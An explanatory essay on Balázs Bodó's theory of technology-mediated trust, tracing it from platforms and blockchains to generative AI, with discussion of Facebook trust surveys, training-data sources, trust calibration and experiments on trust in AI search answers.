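# Balázs Bodó on generative AI and trust in information

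## The theory of mediated trust, 2019–2021

Balázs Bodó is an economist and socio-legal researcher who studies how people come to trust one another, and the information they receive, through digital technology. He was born in Győr, Hungary, in 1975, according to the University of Amsterdam. He trained in economics in Budapest and wrote a doctorate in media studies on the history and economic impact of copyright piracy. In 2013 he moved to the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam. He has long studied shadow libraries, which are websites that give away copyrighted books without permission. In *Can scholarly pirate libraries bridge the knowledge access gap?*, Bodó, Antal and Puha (2020) analysed server logs from a copy of Library Genesis, one of the largest shadow libraries, and found that richer regions used it most. He also used a five-year European grant, which the Weizenbaum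 Institute puts at €1.5 million, to found a research group on blockchains, ledgers that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner can rewrite them. Since early 2025 he has held the Amsterdam chair in Information Law and Policy, with special emphasis on Technology Governance. He gave his inaugural lecture, *The governance of technology, the government of the self and of others*, in April 2026.

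Bodó argues that people now depend on digital systems when deciding which strangers, sellers and news items to trust, but have no good way of finding out whether the systems themselves deserve trust. *Mediated trust* (Bodó, 2021) sets out the full argument. He had a first version ready in September 2019, when he also lectured on the subject in Berlin. His examples at the time were Uber and blockchains (Weizenbaum Institute, *Mediating trust with technology on a planetary scale*, 2019).

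Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content on request, came into the argument later. The best-known kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on very large amounts of text, and it answers a question by producing new text piece by piece. This process does not in itself check each sentence against the facts, so readers have to decide how far to rely on the answer.

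### Trust, risk and trustworthiness

For Bodó, trust between people is a willingness to cooperate despite uncertainty and potential harm. Trust in institutions and machines is likewise a willingness to rely on them despite the risk of being let down. Bodó uses "risk" more broadly than insurers do, to mean any future event, calculable or not, that calls for a leap of faith. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities and safeguards that make a person, institution or system deserve trust, whether or not anybody trusts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust a swindler.

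Interpersonal trust grows out of acquaintance, shared background and reputation. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam (2025), Bodó gives the example of the barista near the office: you see each other every day, start to chat and learn each other's names. Such trust is not enough when someone puts savings in a bank or swallows a prescribed pill, because they are relying on people they will never meet. That requires institutional trust, which covers both trust in bodies such as courts, universities and news organisations and the trust between strangers that these bodies make possible.

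Institutions supply both familiarity and organised distrust. Churches, newspapers, firms and professional associations give strangers shared knowledge and rules, and so a rough idea of what to expect from each other. Drawing on the sociologists Susan Shapiro and Piotr Sztompka, Bodó argues that people in Western democracies trust institutions largely because auditors, courts, insurers and rival branches of government check them. Distrust in this sense means dealing carefully with a partner who may be unreliable but cannot be avoided, rather than refusing to cooperate. In the 2025 interview, Bodó applied this idea to the Dutch benefits scandal, which brought down a government. He blames the officials and bodies that were responsible for stopping a bad algorithm and failed to do so, while many people still blame a discriminatory algorithm.

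Trust lies somewhere between faith and confidence, depending on how well these arrangements work. Faith is belief in a good outcome that nobody can verify, while confidence rests on knowledge and on some ability to limit the damage if things go wrong.

### Why the older arrangements strain

Personal acquaintance creates trust among neighbours and kin, and most modern institutions work within a nation state. Bodó holds that too much of life now takes place beyond the reach of both. Following the sociologist Ulrich Beck, he points to risks that national institutions did not create and cannot contain, such as pandemics, ecological damage and exposure to global financial markets. After the Second World War, governments responded by building supranational bodies such as the World Health Organization and the European Union. Over the same decades, researchers recorded falling trust in national institutions,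 and Bodó thinks populist movements responded to this decline by offering simple explanations and scapegoats.

Bodó argues that digitisation made matters worse in two ways. First, technology entered almost every setting in which trust forms, from dating to policing, and brought unfamiliar risks. Second, the new systems are mostly not subject to the kinds of checks that keep banks and hospitals trustworthy. Some of their builders deliberately resist regulation, and it is unclear whether national rules could govern a global network in any case.

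The evidence for this half of the diagnosis is weaker than for the first. The studies of declining trust that Bodó cites appeared between 1975 and 2005, before smartphones and most of today's platforms, so they cannot show how digital technology affected trust. Bodó has since changed his emphasis. He told the University of Amsterdam in 2025 that ups and downs in trust are not necessarily bad, and that the crisis is the breakdown of the ways societies manage distrust.

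### What trust mediators do

For Bodó, a trust mediator is a technical system, together with the company or community that runs it, through which people come to trust others or information. Airbnb as a trust mediator therefore includes its staff, investors, house rules and business model as well as its software and data. He calls the trust that people form through such systems "technology-mediated trust".

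Some digital systems affect trust indirectly. Friends who keep in touch through a messaging app still trust each other for the same reasons as before, but filters, rankings and defaults chosen by a company shape what they see of each other. When a hospital adopts diagnostic software, its patients depend on the software as well as the hospital. Other systems are meant to produce trust directly, and Bodó sorts these by how they reduce uncertainty. Bodó's slides for an October 2020 talk associate each method with control of the past, the present or the future.

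Reputation systems use information about the past. Uber, eBay and dating apps turn ratings, reviews, photographs and records of earlier transactions into a profile that a stranger can read in seconds. Credit scoring in the United States did something similar long before. Bodó worries that reputation, once a by-product of living among other people, is becoming an industrial good that companies can quantify, trade and withhold. He calls this process the commodification of trust and discusses it at more length in *The commodification of trust* (2021).

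Blockchains and other distributed ledgers control what participants can do in the present. Their designers write the rules into the software so that participants cannot break them. A smart contract, a program that runs on such a ledger, can release a payment automatically once a stated condition is met. Each party then relies less on the other's character and much more on the quality of the code. Bodó's slides include the case of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in its program to drain tens of millions of dollars from it.

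AI-based prediction deals with the future. The mediator analyses large amounts of data about past behaviour to estimate what is relevant, safe or likely. Google's PageRank algorithm turned the pattern of links between web pages into a measure of relevance, and Facebook and Twitter analyse how posts spread to filter out unreliable material. Bodó calls this trust from insight. He adds that the results are often contentious or plainly wrong, but that people still find the systems hard to avoid.

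### A stranger's flat

Suppose a traveller wants to rent a flat for a week from a stranger. She has to trust the host, and she risks losing her money on a flat that is dirty, dangerous or does not exist. Fifty years ago she would have asked a friend of a friend, or gone to a hotel and relied on its brand and licence.

Airbnb, the mediator, replaces both. It shows her what earlier guests wrote about the host, which is control of the past. It holds her payment until after she arrives and binds both sides to its terms, which is control of the present. The host runs a risk too, and according to Bodó's slides, Airbnb claims to protect hosts by using an AI system to screen out psychopathic guests. Consumer law, courts and insurers also support this arrangement, though less directly.

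The traveller relies on both the host and Airbnb. She trusts the host because of the information Airbnb shows her, which is only as good as Airbnb's way of collecting and checking it. If half the reviews are fake, she can reason well and still choose the wrong flat. Bodó notes that mediators collect such information without necessarily verifying it systematically, and have little incentive to take responsibility when trust fails. They leave the traveller to do her own due diligence with information they supply. A University of Sydney project on mediated trust has since taken up this distinction between trust through technology and trust in technology.

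### Ability, benevolence, integrity

Bodó assesses whether the mediators deserve trust using a standard framework from management research, which Roger Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. In this framework, a trustworthy party has the ability to do what others expect of it, the benevolence to look after their interests even when this somewhat harms its own, and the integrity to act on principles they share.

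A system's ability is hard to judge because users have only their own experience or other people's to go on. Experience is a poor guide when engineers keep changing the system, when it gives each user different results, when the results are probabilistic, or when the same technology serves very different purposes in different places. Someone could in principle pool millions of these experiences and look for patterns. The companies do this, but Bodó found no outside body with access to the pooled data or the means to build its own. Ability also includes human work, such as handling complaints and correcting mistakes. Human review is expensive and does not scale, so companies have an incentive to standardise it, cut it back and send it to subcontractors in low-income countries.

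Bodó argues that users cannot count on a company's benevolence because they lack knowledge and power. The company knows a great deal about its users, who know almost nothing about its inner workings. Shareholders, advertisers and governments can each pressure a company to serve them. Users mostly cannot, since many pay no fee, have no say in governance and would lose too much by leaving. Calculated trust is therefore impossible, and users are left with faith, which Bodó compares to the relation between believers and an inscrutable god. The argument is strong against a social network funded by advertising but weaker against Airbnb, which earns fees on bookings and loses money when guests stop coming back.

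Bodó makes two points about integrity. Companies that set out to disrupt an industry also disrupt the expectations on which people based their trust, so they can hardly share those expectations. A company that serves the whole world also cannot share everyone's values, because what it does to satisfy one government offends users elsewhere. This second point seems too severe as a test of trustworthiness, since a global bank or a United Nations agency would also fail it.

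Bodó concludes that, at best, nobody can establish whether trust mediators are trustworthy. At worst, he argues, the mediators lack ability, benevolence or integrity, so people should not trust them.

### Reactors, airliners and the track record

A few months after the article appeared online, Bodó compared digital systems with nuclear power in a podcast interview, TrustTalk's *Global Institutions and Technology-Mediated Trust* (2020). According to the episode's summary, he said that people could verify the trustworthiness of some technologies, such as the workings of nuclear reactors, but that this is much harder with digital technologies. He knew the nuclear debate from a 2011 study, listed in his *Curriculum Vitae*, of how the Hungarian media received the Fukushima meltdown.

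In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) gives good grounds for doubting that the access that makes the comparison appealing is enough to establish a reactor's reliability. Reactor physics is public, the regulator reviews the design before construction, and inspectors can enter the plant. But regulators commonly require critical parts to average a billion hours between failures, and demonstrating this directly would take more than 114,000 years of testing without a fault. Engineers therefore test components for shorter periods and calculate the reliability of the whole, assuming, for example, that a backup will not fail for the same reason as the part it backs up. The safety case for Fukushima rested on mistaken assumptions of this sort about the backup generators, and about tsunamis. Operating experience is not enough to demonstrate the required reliability either. Some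 400 reactors of widely differing designs were running in 2011, and even a spotless record since the start of the nuclear age would have been too short by a factor of about ten.

Airliners face the same demand, yet their reliability is well established. Downer explains that regulators infer it mainly from the record of earlier aircraft rather than from tests. Each new airliner differs only slightly from predecessors that have flown millions of times, and manufacturers investigate every crash and apply the lessons to the next design. Concorde, which broke with this pattern, made about 50,000 flights, compared with some 232 million for the Boeing 737, and its single crash made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary jets.

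So Bodó's comparison is misleading. Inspectors can examine a reactor closely and still not know how often reactors of its kind will fail, while airline passengers have excellent reason to board without examining the plane. The contrast holds only for access, since a public authority can demand to see how a reactor works, but in 2020 few could demand the same of a ranking algorithm.

The airliner example is also relevant to the inference from "we cannot verify it" to "we have no reason to trust it", which is invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust can be justified even when the trusted party turns out not to be trustworthy. Justified trust therefore cannot require establishing trustworthiness first. People often trust on the basis of a track record, and years of uneventful bookings are a reason to trust Airbnb.

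Bodó's remarks on experience are a partial answer, because they describe a technology that lacks what makes the aviation record informative. Suppose the traveller has had twenty good stays in a row. Even if one stay in seven went badly, she would have had nearly a 5 per cent chance of such a run, so she can rule out very little from her own history. To exclude a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same assurance, she would need about 3,000 good stays, all under the same version of the system. Only the company has records on that scale. The reviews she reads are a kind of track record, but one compiled by the company whose trustworthiness is in doubt. She also cannot learn from a pleasant week in a clean flat about harms she would never notice, such as the sale of her data or a search ranking that favours the hosts who bring in the most money.

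Bodó makes two different claims in similar words. The first is that outsiders cannot tell whether mediators deserve trust, which supports suspending judgement or trusting cautiously. The second, made in a 2020 seminar abstract for the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, is that "what little we know" about these technologies gives no reason to trust them. In 2025 Bodó called it foolish to rely on them as people do. This second claim needs grounds for suspicion. The conflict of interest discussed under benevolence provides some, though more for certain companies than for others. The instability of the software provides none, since a system that changes every week may be getting better. The arguments therefore support a narrower conclusion than "no reason to trust". Users often have some reason, but it covers only the outcomes they can see, and outsiders cannot measure how strong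 it is.

### AI before the chatbots

The AI discussed in the 2021 article sorts, scores and predicts. Hospitals use it for diagnosis, police forces use it to forecast crime, and newspapers use it to pick stories for each reader. Bodó objects that such systems produce probabilistic results in ways that are hard to follow, which leaves room for undetected bias and makes it hard to hold anyone to account. He mentions a reported case at Twitter, where an automated filter meant for Nazi hate speech began to catch Republican politicians. He writes that institutions that hand their decisions to such systems turn into "slot machines" and that confidence in them will inevitably fall.

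He gives no data for the prediction, and it seems to conflict with the rest of the theory. If people have for years relied on mediators whose trustworthiness they could not establish, then trust does not follow trustworthiness closely, and confidence in an opaque institution might just as well last.

The article does not cover machines that write. Bodó's 2020 slides list deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people), but only as one of several troubling cases. Several of his objections would apply to large language models with little change, since their answers are probabilistic, differ between users and change with each new version. His basic model fits less well because it includes a trustor, a mediator, and another person or a source that exists independently of the mediator. The traveller, for example, eventually meets her host and sees the flat. A chatbot that answers from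 its training produces the information itself, and there is often no independent person or source for the user to reach. Bodó returned to trust mediators in Bodó, Weigl and Araujo (2026), *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, which names AI alongside the platforms.

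## From social media to generative AI, 2022–2024

The 2021 article made many theoretical claims about why people trust platforms but contained no survey. In 2022 Bodó and two Hungarian political scientists, Márton Bene and Zsolt Boda, tested some of these claims on Facebook users. Their working paper, *Standing naked in the storm* (2023), covers trust in the platform and trust "on" it, meaning trust in the people and information that users come across there. Bodó began working on generative AI at about the time the paper came out, looking first at what developers train it on.

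### Seven thousand Facebook users

The polling company Ipsos completed 1,000 online interviews per country in the Netherlands, Germany, France, Portugal, Hungary, Greece and Estonia between 25 February and 10 March 2022. *European survey on trust in and on Meta platforms* (Bodó, Bene and colleagues, 2024) describes the sample as representative of adults by age, education and income. All respondents had had a Facebook account within the previous twelve months.

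The working paper distinguishes three "pillars" on which trust in such a platform might rest. Users might feel able to recognise risks and protect themselves. They might believe that Meta, Facebook's owner, is able and willing to protect them. Or they might rely on national and European regulation to control the platform. Bodó, Bene and Boda measured how strongly each belief was associated with trust in Facebook, in its users and in the information on it.

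Trust in and on Facebook mostly followed people's general attitudes to trust, which have little to do with Facebook in particular, and none of the three mattered as much. The authors count this among the "serious deficiencies" in how people trust an important piece of infrastructure, since trust of this kind hardly responds to what the platform does. The finding is also awkward for Bodó's theory that platforms now produce much of the trust between people. If the people who trust strangers on Facebook are those who are trusting in general, then users bring much of their trust with them, and the platform produces less of it than the theory suggests. Facebook may be a poor test, though, because many of its users mainly deal with people they already know, while a traveller on Airbnb needs a reason to trust a particular host.

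Among the beliefs about Facebook itself, users' confidence that they could protect themselves and their faith in Meta mattered most, and the authors consider both shaky. They cite ample evidence that Meta does not act in its users' best interest, and they found that users who felt able to protect themselves hardly seemed to use even the few protective tools Facebook offers. These users' confidence may still be justified, because people can stay safe by ignoring strangers and doubting what they read, without ever opening the privacy settings.

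Regulation hardly mattered to the respondents. The paper calls this "somewhat disturbing" because it regards governments as the only parties able to impose effective safeguards on platforms. The respondents may have been realistic, since the European Union adopted its main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, in October 2022, seven months after the interviews, and the largest platforms did not have to comply until August 2023.

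The same survey data underlie a later journal article, *False sense of security and a flurry of misplaced trust* (2026), which first appeared online in April 2025. It adds a finding about how the two main beliefs work together. One might expect them to compensate for each other, so that a user who doubts Meta could fall back on her own judgement. In fact each belief went with a smaller gain in trust when the other was weak. Statisticians usually express such a pattern with a product term:

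trust = a + b × faith + c × confidence + d × (faith × confidence)

Here d is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that both beliefs run from 0 to 1, b and c are 1, and d is 2. Complete faith in Meta, compared with none, then adds one point of trust for a user with no confidence in herself and three points for a fully confident user. Users who hold both beliefs therefore trust the most, and they are also the most exposed if both beliefs are wrong.

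In slides from 2024, Bodó and colleagues describe the result in causal terms, saying that trust "depends on" self-confidence and on faith in Meta. One round of interviews cannot establish this. The influence could run the other way, as when someone who has used Facebook happily for ten years concludes that the company must be looking after her and that she must be good at spotting trouble. A third factor, such as an easy-going temperament, could also produce both the beliefs and the trust, and researchers can adjust only for traits they thought to measure. With 1,000 interviews, a percentage for one country is accurate to within about three points, but a large sample does not show whether a correlation is causal. To identify causes, researchers would have to interview the same people repeatedly and see which attitude changed first, or run an experiment, for instance by teaching a randomly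 chosen half of the users to use Facebook's safety tools and comparing the two halves later.

People who had left Facebook years earlier because they distrusted it were not eligible for the survey, so it probably overstates trust in Facebook. The timing may also have affected the answers. Interviews began the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia blocked Facebook before they ended. Propaganda and the reliability of online information were in the news every day, perhaps most of all in Estonia.

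### What goes into a model

The Open Knowledge Foundation interviewed Bodó at the end of November 2022, starting with the arrest in Argentina of the creators of Z-Library, a large shadow library. OpenAI released ChatGPT at almost the same time, and piracy and AI soon turned out to be connected. In 2023 Bodó published an essay in Hungarian whose title means "The role of digital grey markets in the political economy of artificial intelligence", in a volume from Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest.

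The best-known link between such markets and AI is a collection called Books3. According to Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems*, it held roughly 191,000 copyrighted titles taken from the pirate website Bibliotik. Books3 was part of the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of English text that the research group EleutherAI assembled in 2020. The Pile became one of the two most widely used training sets for large language models. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, but copies had already spread. Shadow libraries, which Bodó had studied as a way for readers to get books, had thus become a source of training data for the AI industry.

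In an interview, Bodó objected to the way companies train AI. According to IViR's undated Dutch notice about the interview, OpenAI and Google promise benefits, but research shows that their training data are one-sided and limited, which Bodó considers a reason to press "the red pause button".

The choice of texts matters because a model is trained by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model to reduce a penalty. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Over the whole collection, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. Suppose 100 training texts discuss who was to blame for a strike, and 90 blame the union and 10 the employer. A model that has learned these texts perfectly will complete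 the sentence "The strike was the fault of" with the union 90 per cent of the time. If the chatbot always chooses the most likely continuation, it will name the union every time, and the minority view, which a reader could still have found in a library, will disappear from the answers.

Limited data cause a different problem from one-sided data. If no text in the collection covers the strike, the model can still produce a fluent account of it, pieced together from descriptions of other strikes. The user cannot tell from the wording whether the answer is based on reports of the strike itself. Actual chatbots are more complicated, because developers remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material and train the model further on answers that people have rated. Many chatbots can also search the web for texts missing from the training data. Each of these steps can reduce a bias or add a new one.

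Filtering may work much better in some languages than in others. Joris Veerbeek of the Utrecht Data School and Eva Hofman of the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer investigated which Dutch sources went into chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found copyright violations, private data and fake news, and concluded that OpenAI's filter was rather poor for Dutch texts (Utrecht University, *Article by Data School and De Groene on the sources of ChatGPT*, 2023). A Dutch user might therefore get worse answers than an English one from the same product and have no way of noticing.

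All this is a good reason to be careful with a chatbot's answers, but it does not by itself justify a pause, because developers can add missing texts and improve their filters while they go on releasing models. The case for a pause needs a further premise, such as that companies will not fix the problem unless forced to, or that the damage will be hard to undo once schools and newsrooms depend on the models. Bodó's earlier argument that users cannot count on a company's benevolence gives some support to the first premise. The two complaints about training data also conflict, because pirated books made the Pile less limited, and a developer who leaves them out for legal reasons ends up with a narrower collection unless publishers and authors license their work.

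### The double challenge

In December 2023 the University of Amsterdam launched a research programme, led by Bodó, on trust in the digital society. It brings together researchers from five faculties, from law to computer science, and uses university money to attract larger outside grants. Bodó spoke at the launch about "trust challenges in the digital society". The programme's description is unsigned, so it is better read as the group's position than as Bodó's own, although much of it closely follows his theory.

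According to the University of Amsterdam's *Trust in a digital society*, digitisation poses a "double challenge" to trust. First, digital infrastructure needs much better safeguards. Computer scientists, competition lawyers, designers and others have each worked on part of the problem, but together they have failed to prevent mass data leaks, biased algorithmic decisions or even genocide, presumably a reference to Facebook's role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Second, people still use this untrustworthy infrastructure to build trust in each other, while it pushes aside the local customs and public institutions that used to produce that trust.

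Solving the first problem would not necessarily solve the second. Suppose a regulator made Airbnb prove that every review was genuine. A traveller renting a stranger's flat would then have good reason to trust the reviews, but she would still be relying on a foreign company where she might once have asked a friend of a friend. Whether this is a loss depends on why one objects to it. The programme's complaint is largely that the new intermediaries are opaque, unaccountable and driven by profit, and strict rules could change at least the first two. It also holds that changing the infrastructure changes the nature of the trust. That would be true even if the platform were perfectly honest, but it is not obviously bad.

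The programme's argument is less careful about AI than elsewhere. IViR's *Trust in the digital Society*, which announces the programme, distinguishes AI, whose trustworthiness is difficult to establish, from social media, which have proved untrustworthy. A few paragraphs later, it calls digital infrastructures in general "fundamentally untrustworthy". This treats the lack of evidence about AI's trustworthiness as grounds for calling it untrustworthy.

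Neither text mentions chatbots. The systems they list as producers of trust are blockchains, automated filters, recommender systems and reputation platforms. Both texts also refer to "the current pandemic", so most of their content probably predates ChatGPT. By October 2024 this had changed. *Trust in the digital society* (Bodo, Engelmann and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for a seminar at the European Commission's Competence Centre on Behavioural Insights, lists AI alongside dating apps, social media and search engines as a new technological way of producing trust. It also names generative AI as one of the programme's research topics.

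### Trusting the chatbot and trusting the answer

The research on generative AI in these slides is about trust calibration, which means matching how much people trust a system to how much it deserves trust. It is most likely the work of Theo Araujo, a communication scientist at the University of Amsterdam, and colleagues, rather than Bodó, since the slides just before it present Araujo's surveys of public opinion on AI. In one, Araujo, ter Hoeven and de Vreese asked a representative sample of 981 Dutch people about AI in finance, government, health care, the media and the workplace. Such surveys measure attitudes to AI in general, whereas the newer research starts from the questions people actually ask a chatbot.

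The calibration model centres on a distinction between trust in the source (the chatbot) and trust in the message (the information in a particular answer). People can easily have one without the other. Someone may think highly of a chatbot and still reject its claim that her street does not exist, or distrust chatbots on principle and still accept a recipe from one.

A made-up example shows why the distinction matters for calibration. A user asks a chatbot 100 questions. It correctly answers 76 of the 80 about general knowledge but only 10 of the 20 about her town council's rules, so it is right 86 per cent of the time. If she trusts every answer to that degree, her trust in the source is perfectly calibrated, but she trusts the council answers far too much and the others slightly too little. By checking only the 20 council answers, she can catch 10 of the 14 mistakes. To do that, she has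 to know which kind of question the chatbot handles badly, and she cannot learn this from a general opinion of the chatbot.

The model groups the factors that may affect trust. Some are characteristics of the user, such as age, privacy concerns, digital skills, a general readiness to trust technology, and "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys thinking things through. Others are what people ask and what sort of answer they get. A third group covers perceptions of the system, including anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in it. Trust and use then influence each other over time. This makes calibration difficult, because a user who accepts an answer without checking it does not learn whether it was right, and can mistake a long series of such answers for a good track record.

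As remedies, Araujo and colleagues consider teaching people about generative AI and changing how the system communicates with them, for example by having it flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The Facebook survey gives a reason for caution about teaching. People who were more confident in their ability to cope tended to trust the platform more, but they apparently did not use the protective tools much. A course that made people feel competent without making them check more answers could leave their trust worse calibrated. Data on Facebook users in 2022 cannot establish that this would happen with chatbots, but an evaluation of such a course should measure checking as well as confidence.

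To study use directly, the researchers asked people to donate their ChatGPT histories. In data donation, users obtain a copy of their own records from a company and pass it on to researchers, so the company does not have to give researchers access to its archive. This partly overcomes an obstacle Bodó described in 2021, when he found no outside body with access to the pooled experience of a platform's users.

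The pilot collected 52 donations. On average, donors had asked 131 questions over 226 days between their first and last chats. Dividing the averages gives about four questions a week, which is modest use. But Bodó and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that donors differed widely, even after they excluded one extreme case. A few heavy users may have pulled the average well above what was typical.

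A larger sample would reduce that problem but not the bias in who volunteers. People who worry about privacy are less likely to hand over months of conversations, and the model is meant to explain how privacy concern, among other traits, affects trust. The histories also record only people's questions and ChatGPT's answers. To find out how well the donors' trust was calibrated, the researchers would have to ask them which answers they had believed and check whether those answers were correct.

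## Generative AI as a trust mediator, 2025–2026

On 13 February 2025, Bodó posted a call for papers for an August conference in Amsterdam on trust to nettime, a mailing list for criticism of internet culture and politics. He added a few paragraphs above the call, including a blunt remark about AI.

Bodó wrote that communities are fragmenting, partly because the institutions that used to produce trust are quickly breaking down. These include science, serious journalism, public education, expertise, accountable public administration and supranational bodies such as the United Nations. He argued that nation states cannot deal with planetary crises and that private technology companies are the only actors left on that scale. In his view, trust requires some consensus in society about the future and how to get there, but these companies are unable and apparently unwilling to produce it, and instead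 produce "dissensus" or, in the case of AI, "nonsense".

The post goes further than the 2021 article, which mainly objected that nobody could check the companies. But Bodó was asking the list for feedback and gave no evidence, so the post is best read as a hypothesis.

The premise about consensus seems too strong. A traveller who rents a stranger's flat must expect the host to hand over the keys, but the two can disagree completely about the future of society. Courts and parliaments exist largely for people who disagree, and Bodó's own account of organised distrust explains how such institutions make it safe to deal with opponents. The premise is more plausible if the consensus concerns procedure, such as which bodies are competent to decide whether a medicine is safe.

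"Nonsense" is also ambiguous. It could mean that most of what AI produces is wrong or meaningless, or that AI mixes sense and error so smoothly that readers cannot tell them apart. The second could be true even of a system that is usually right.

### Who ends up with the risk

Bodó made a more careful argument with Linda Weigl and Theo Araujo in *Governance by trust mediators in the digital society*, published in the Journal of Trust Research in January 2026. According to the Amsterdam School of Communication Research (ASCoR), Araujo also leads cAlibrate, a project on how people use generative AI and how well they calibrate their trust in it.

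The article reviews existing research. Its central idea is that digital technologies "remediate" trust, in the sense of moving it into a new medium, not repairing it. Bodó and colleagues argue that this creates new risks and vulnerabilities and shifts old ones to different people. They use six domains to illustrate how interpersonal and institutional trust change, and ask how mediators succeed or fail in absorbing and redistributing risk. Only subscribers can read the full text. The public abstract does not name the six domains, mentions AI only alongside platforms, and makes no specific claim about news, science or education.

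It is easier to find out who bears the loss when trust is misplaced than to answer Bodó's 2021 question of whether a mediator deserves trust. Outsiders can often learn who bears the loss from contracts, refund policies and court judgments, while judging whether a mediator deserves trust would require them to know a great deal about its workings and motives. The question about risk also allows for a favourable answer, since a mediator helps its users when it takes over a risk they used to bear.

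### A health story

The following example does not come from Bodó. A woman who takes a common heartburn medicine hears that a new study links it to kidney disease. In the past, she would have looked for the story in a newspaper. A reporter would have read the study and phoned a kidney specialist, an editor would have asked how large the effect was, and the paper would have published the result under its own name. If the story was wrong and she stopped taking her pills, she would have borne the medical risk without compensation from the paper. The paper would have risked its reputation, because doctors and rival papers could expose the mistake and press for a correction.

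A newspaper reader now asks a chatbot about a medical finding. She can mention her age and dose and ask whether the finding applies to her, which no newspaper could tell her, so she may be less likely to misapply a general story to her own case. But she still bears the medical risk, and she now has to do much of the checking an editor used to do. No specialist will write in to correct the answer, because nobody else sees it. She has also told a company about her health, which buying a newspaper did not require. The newspaper's reputation suffers if the chatbot wrongly attributes a false claim to it, and if too many readers stay away, the newspaper may no longer be able to pay its reporters.

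Even if newspapers and chatbots made equally many mistakes, the mistakes would reach people differently. Suppose 100,000 people follow 50 health stories, and a newspaper gets one of the stories wrong while a chatbot gets one answer in 50 wrong. The newspaper misleads all 100,000 people once. The chatbot misleads 2,000 on each story, which also adds up to 100,000 mistaken beliefs. But any specialist can spot the newspaper's mistake in print, and one correction can reach many of the people it misled, whereas the chatbot's mistakes are scattered across private conversations and each user has to discover her own.

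This example gives "dissensus" a concrete meaning, although Bodó does not spell it out. 98,000 people believe one thing about a story and 2,000 believe another, and they have no common text to argue about. One advantage of scattered mistakes is that no single mistake misleads everybody. In practice, mistakes are less scattered than in the example, since people who ask the same model the same question often get the same wrong answer. The company can then correct it for everyone if somebody notices and reports it.

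Many people get AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 search queries through Google in each of seven countries in the autumn of 2024. Google returned an AI-written answer to 51 per cent of the health queries but to 1 per cent of those that mentioned Covid. The Covid figure comes from 74 queries, but the gap suggests that Google was deciding topic by topic how much risk of error to accept.

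### More trusted than newspapers

British adults apparently trust chatbots more than newspapers and television but less than experts and online search. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 people in December 2025 and found this pattern on all six topics they asked about. Each person rated six sources of information on two randomly chosen topics, so about 640 people answered for each topic. On health, 66.9 per cent trusted chatbots at least somewhat and 18 per cent trusted them very much. About as many people trusted chatbots at least somewhat on public services, climate change and legal matters, but the share fell to 63 per cent for elections and 37.6 per cent for personal relationships.

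The survey only partly supports Bodó's claim that the older institutions are losing their power to produce trust. Trust in expertise appears high and trust in journalism low, although the survey grouped all newspapers and television together, so the tabloids may have pulled down the rating of the serious press. Showing a decline in either would require answers to the same question from earlier years.

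In Bodó's Facebook survey, trust mostly followed people's general attitudes. The British respondents' trust also varied by topic, and they were much warier of advice on relationships than of legal information. Enock and Margetts did not compare trust with the accuracy of the answers, so their survey does not show whether respondents were wary of the right topics.

The sample probably overstates trust. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies, and about 68 per cent of their respondents used chatbots at least weekly. In an Ipsos survey for the BBC, which they cite, only 35 per cent did. Weekly use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. On health, weekly users had 3.64 times the odds of trusting chatbots, where the odds are the ratio of people who trust to people who do not. Combined with the overall figure of 67 per cent, this implies that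 roughly 76 per cent of weekly users and 47 per cent of the others trusted chatbots on health. If only 35 per cent of respondents had been weekly users, as in the Ipsos survey, the overall figure would have been about 57 per cent. This correction is rough, since Britons who do not use survey websites may differ in other ways, but it still leaves a majority.

### Links that nobody checks

Bodó's claim that users have to judge a mediator by information the mediator supplies is easier to test in an experiment. Li and Aral ran one in March and April 2024 with 4,927 Americans, who read Google's AI-written answers to nine questions on subjects from gun control to vaccines. They told one group that AI had written the answers. They showed a second group the same texts formatted as ordinary search results and falsely told them that AI had not created the texts. The remaining groups saw the AI answers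 with one extra feature each, such as references or coloured highlighting of doubtful statements. Everyone rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and Li and Aral averaged the ratings into a trust score.

References raised the score by 0.09 points, and by about as much when Li and Aral replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants who had references spent about six seconds longer on each page, but Li and Aral found no sign that these participants noticed the bad links. Two of Google's original answers were faulty. One listed a tetanus booster every ten years for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommended the booster for a much wider age range.

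So a sign of reliability raised trust whether or not it was genuine, as fake reviews might on Airbnb. This supports Bodó's claim only weakly, because 0.09 points is very little on a seven-point scale and a single bad link is easy to miss. References would let the woman check the chatbot's answer, but they might also lead her to trust it more without checking.

The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points, even though many participants saw green passages, which marked statements Google could support, as well as orange ones, which marked statements it could not. This result is relevant to the calibration research in Amsterdam, where Araujo and colleagues have considered flagging answers that are likely to be wrong. However, the experiment cannot show whether flags improve calibration, because participants rated whole answers. Someone who doubted only the orange sentences could have given the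 same lower score as someone who became suspicious of everything.

Li and Aral also report that people trust AI search less than traditional search, but chance could easily explain this result. The difference was 0.043 points, which was statistically significant in their main analysis. When they reshuffled the group assignments at random 500 times, however, 27 per cent of the runs produced a difference at least as large. The main analysis probably overstated the precision of the estimate because it treated 44,343 ratings as independent, although each person had given nine of them. Participants were also 0.14 points less willing to share the AI answers with a friend, and that difference remained statistically significant in the reshuffling test.

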